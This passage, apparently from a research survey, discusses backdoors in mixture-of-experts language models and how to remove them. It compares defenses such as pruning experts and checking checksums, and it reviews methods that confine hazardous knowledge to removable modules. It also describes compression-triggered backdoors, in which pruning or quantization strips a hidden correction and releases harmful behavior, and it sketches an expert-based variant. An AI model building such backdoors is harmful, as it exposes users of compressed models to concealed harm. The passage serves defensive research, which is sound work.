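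| Response | What it requires | Backdoor in a few experts | Backdoor in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or blocking little-used experts | Ordinary prompts | Works if those experts are little used, at a cost to ability | Leaves the altered parts in place |
| Restoring experts | Trusted copy | Stopped BadMoE | No effect if the experts are unchanged |
| Restoring all changed parts | Trusted copy | Works, but discards the fine-tuning | Works, but discards the fine-tuning |
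| Retraining chosen experts | Examples of the bad behavior | Untested on backdoors | Untested, and attention stays altered |
| Verifying a checksum | Authentic checksum from the developer | Reveals any change since release | Reveals any change since release |

### What compression does to hidden behavior

Many people delete experts to fit a large model into less memory. This could remove a backdoor by accident, but it could also remove experts that keep the model safe.

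Evidence is mixed on whether compressing MoE models makes them less safe. *SafeStart* (2026) cites a finding that it does, while *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports broadly stable safety scores at several levels of compression. But those scores cover gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgment, and a model could maintain them while losing some of its refusals. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents another pruning method, warns that deleting experts can change safety-related responses even when overall task performance holds up.

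Which experts a compression method deletes also depends on the sample text used to rank them. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) cites a study by Rasymas and Kvedaras in which pruning MoE models based on English text made them worse at Lithuanian. Pruning could similarly remove experts that matter mainly for refusing harmful requests if the sample contained no such requests.

An attacker can make compression the trigger. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a model with harmful behavior in one set of parameters and a correction for it in another. The model behaves normally while both are active. Pruning the model removes the correction, and the harmful behavior begins. *All-in-One* (2026) extends the attack to quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and to model merging. The paper reports that the attack works under most of the settings a user might choose, such as how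 much to prune.

A similar attack using whole experts seems possible, though these two studies don't demonstrate one. The correcting experts would have to run on the same prompts as the harmful behavior, but they could be idle on everything else. A defender who removed the experts least used on ordinary text would then delete the correction and expose users to the harm. Anyone who removes experts should therefore repeat the safety tests on the smaller model.

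### Concentrating dangerous knowledge on purpose

Some researchers have tried to make removal easier by deciding during training where a model stores dangerous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic technique. Normally, each training example can update the whole network. Gradient routing blocks some of those updates so examples on a chosen subject change only a chosen region, which the developer can delete later.

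In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology updated only the reserved parts. For some of the other articles, they switched those parts off, which trained the model to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

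The researchers then retrained the model on biology. It needed 350 training steps to match an ordinary model, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. After RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal vectors on the unwanted subject, relearning took only 50 steps. Selective gradient masking had a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training computation.

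The method also tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the parts reserved for Spanish, the model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Once labeled examples have made a region specialize in a subject, similar unlabeled examples mostly update the same region.

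*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When half the labels were missing, a model with modules removed was as good at those subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labeled text instead left a model as good as an ordinary one after 85%. The developer, rather than a router, chooses which modules are active, so these are not MoE models. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would weaken the separation.

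In one less successful attempt, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masking to confine memorized passages to certain neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did further damage as training progressed.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied the idea to already trained MoE models with a method called REX. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those that run more often on hazardous text than on general text. The developer then trains the new experts only on hazardous text and the old ones only on general text. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts, which the developer then removes. Some of the hazardous knowledge remains elsewhere in the model, so the developer finishes with a light round of RMU.

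The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with them, then cut out again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

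Cutting out the experts removed only part of the knowledge, and RMU removed most of the rest. The cut did target the right experts, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 left its score almost unchanged. As a side effect, Qwen3.5's score on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects.

The last two rows matter most for a public release. Jin and colleagues emphasize the final row, in which the developer puts the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning so that they absorb relevant updates, and then removes them again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the second-to-last row is the better guide to what happens after release. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary fine-tuning undid the whole benefit of RMU, returning the score to where removing the experts alone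 had left it. Removing the experts still helped, since fine-tuning brought Qwen3.5 back to 78.8% when RMU was used alone. The fine-tuning data excluded life-science text, so someone who deliberately taught the model hazardous biology would probably recover more.

None of these experiments involved a planted backdoor. These methods require a developer to label at least some of the unwanted text, but an attacker's poisoned documents arrive unlabeled. Unlabeled text that resembles the labeled examples can still end up in a reserved region, but there is no obvious reason that a poisoned document about an ordinary subject, with a trigger added, would end up there.
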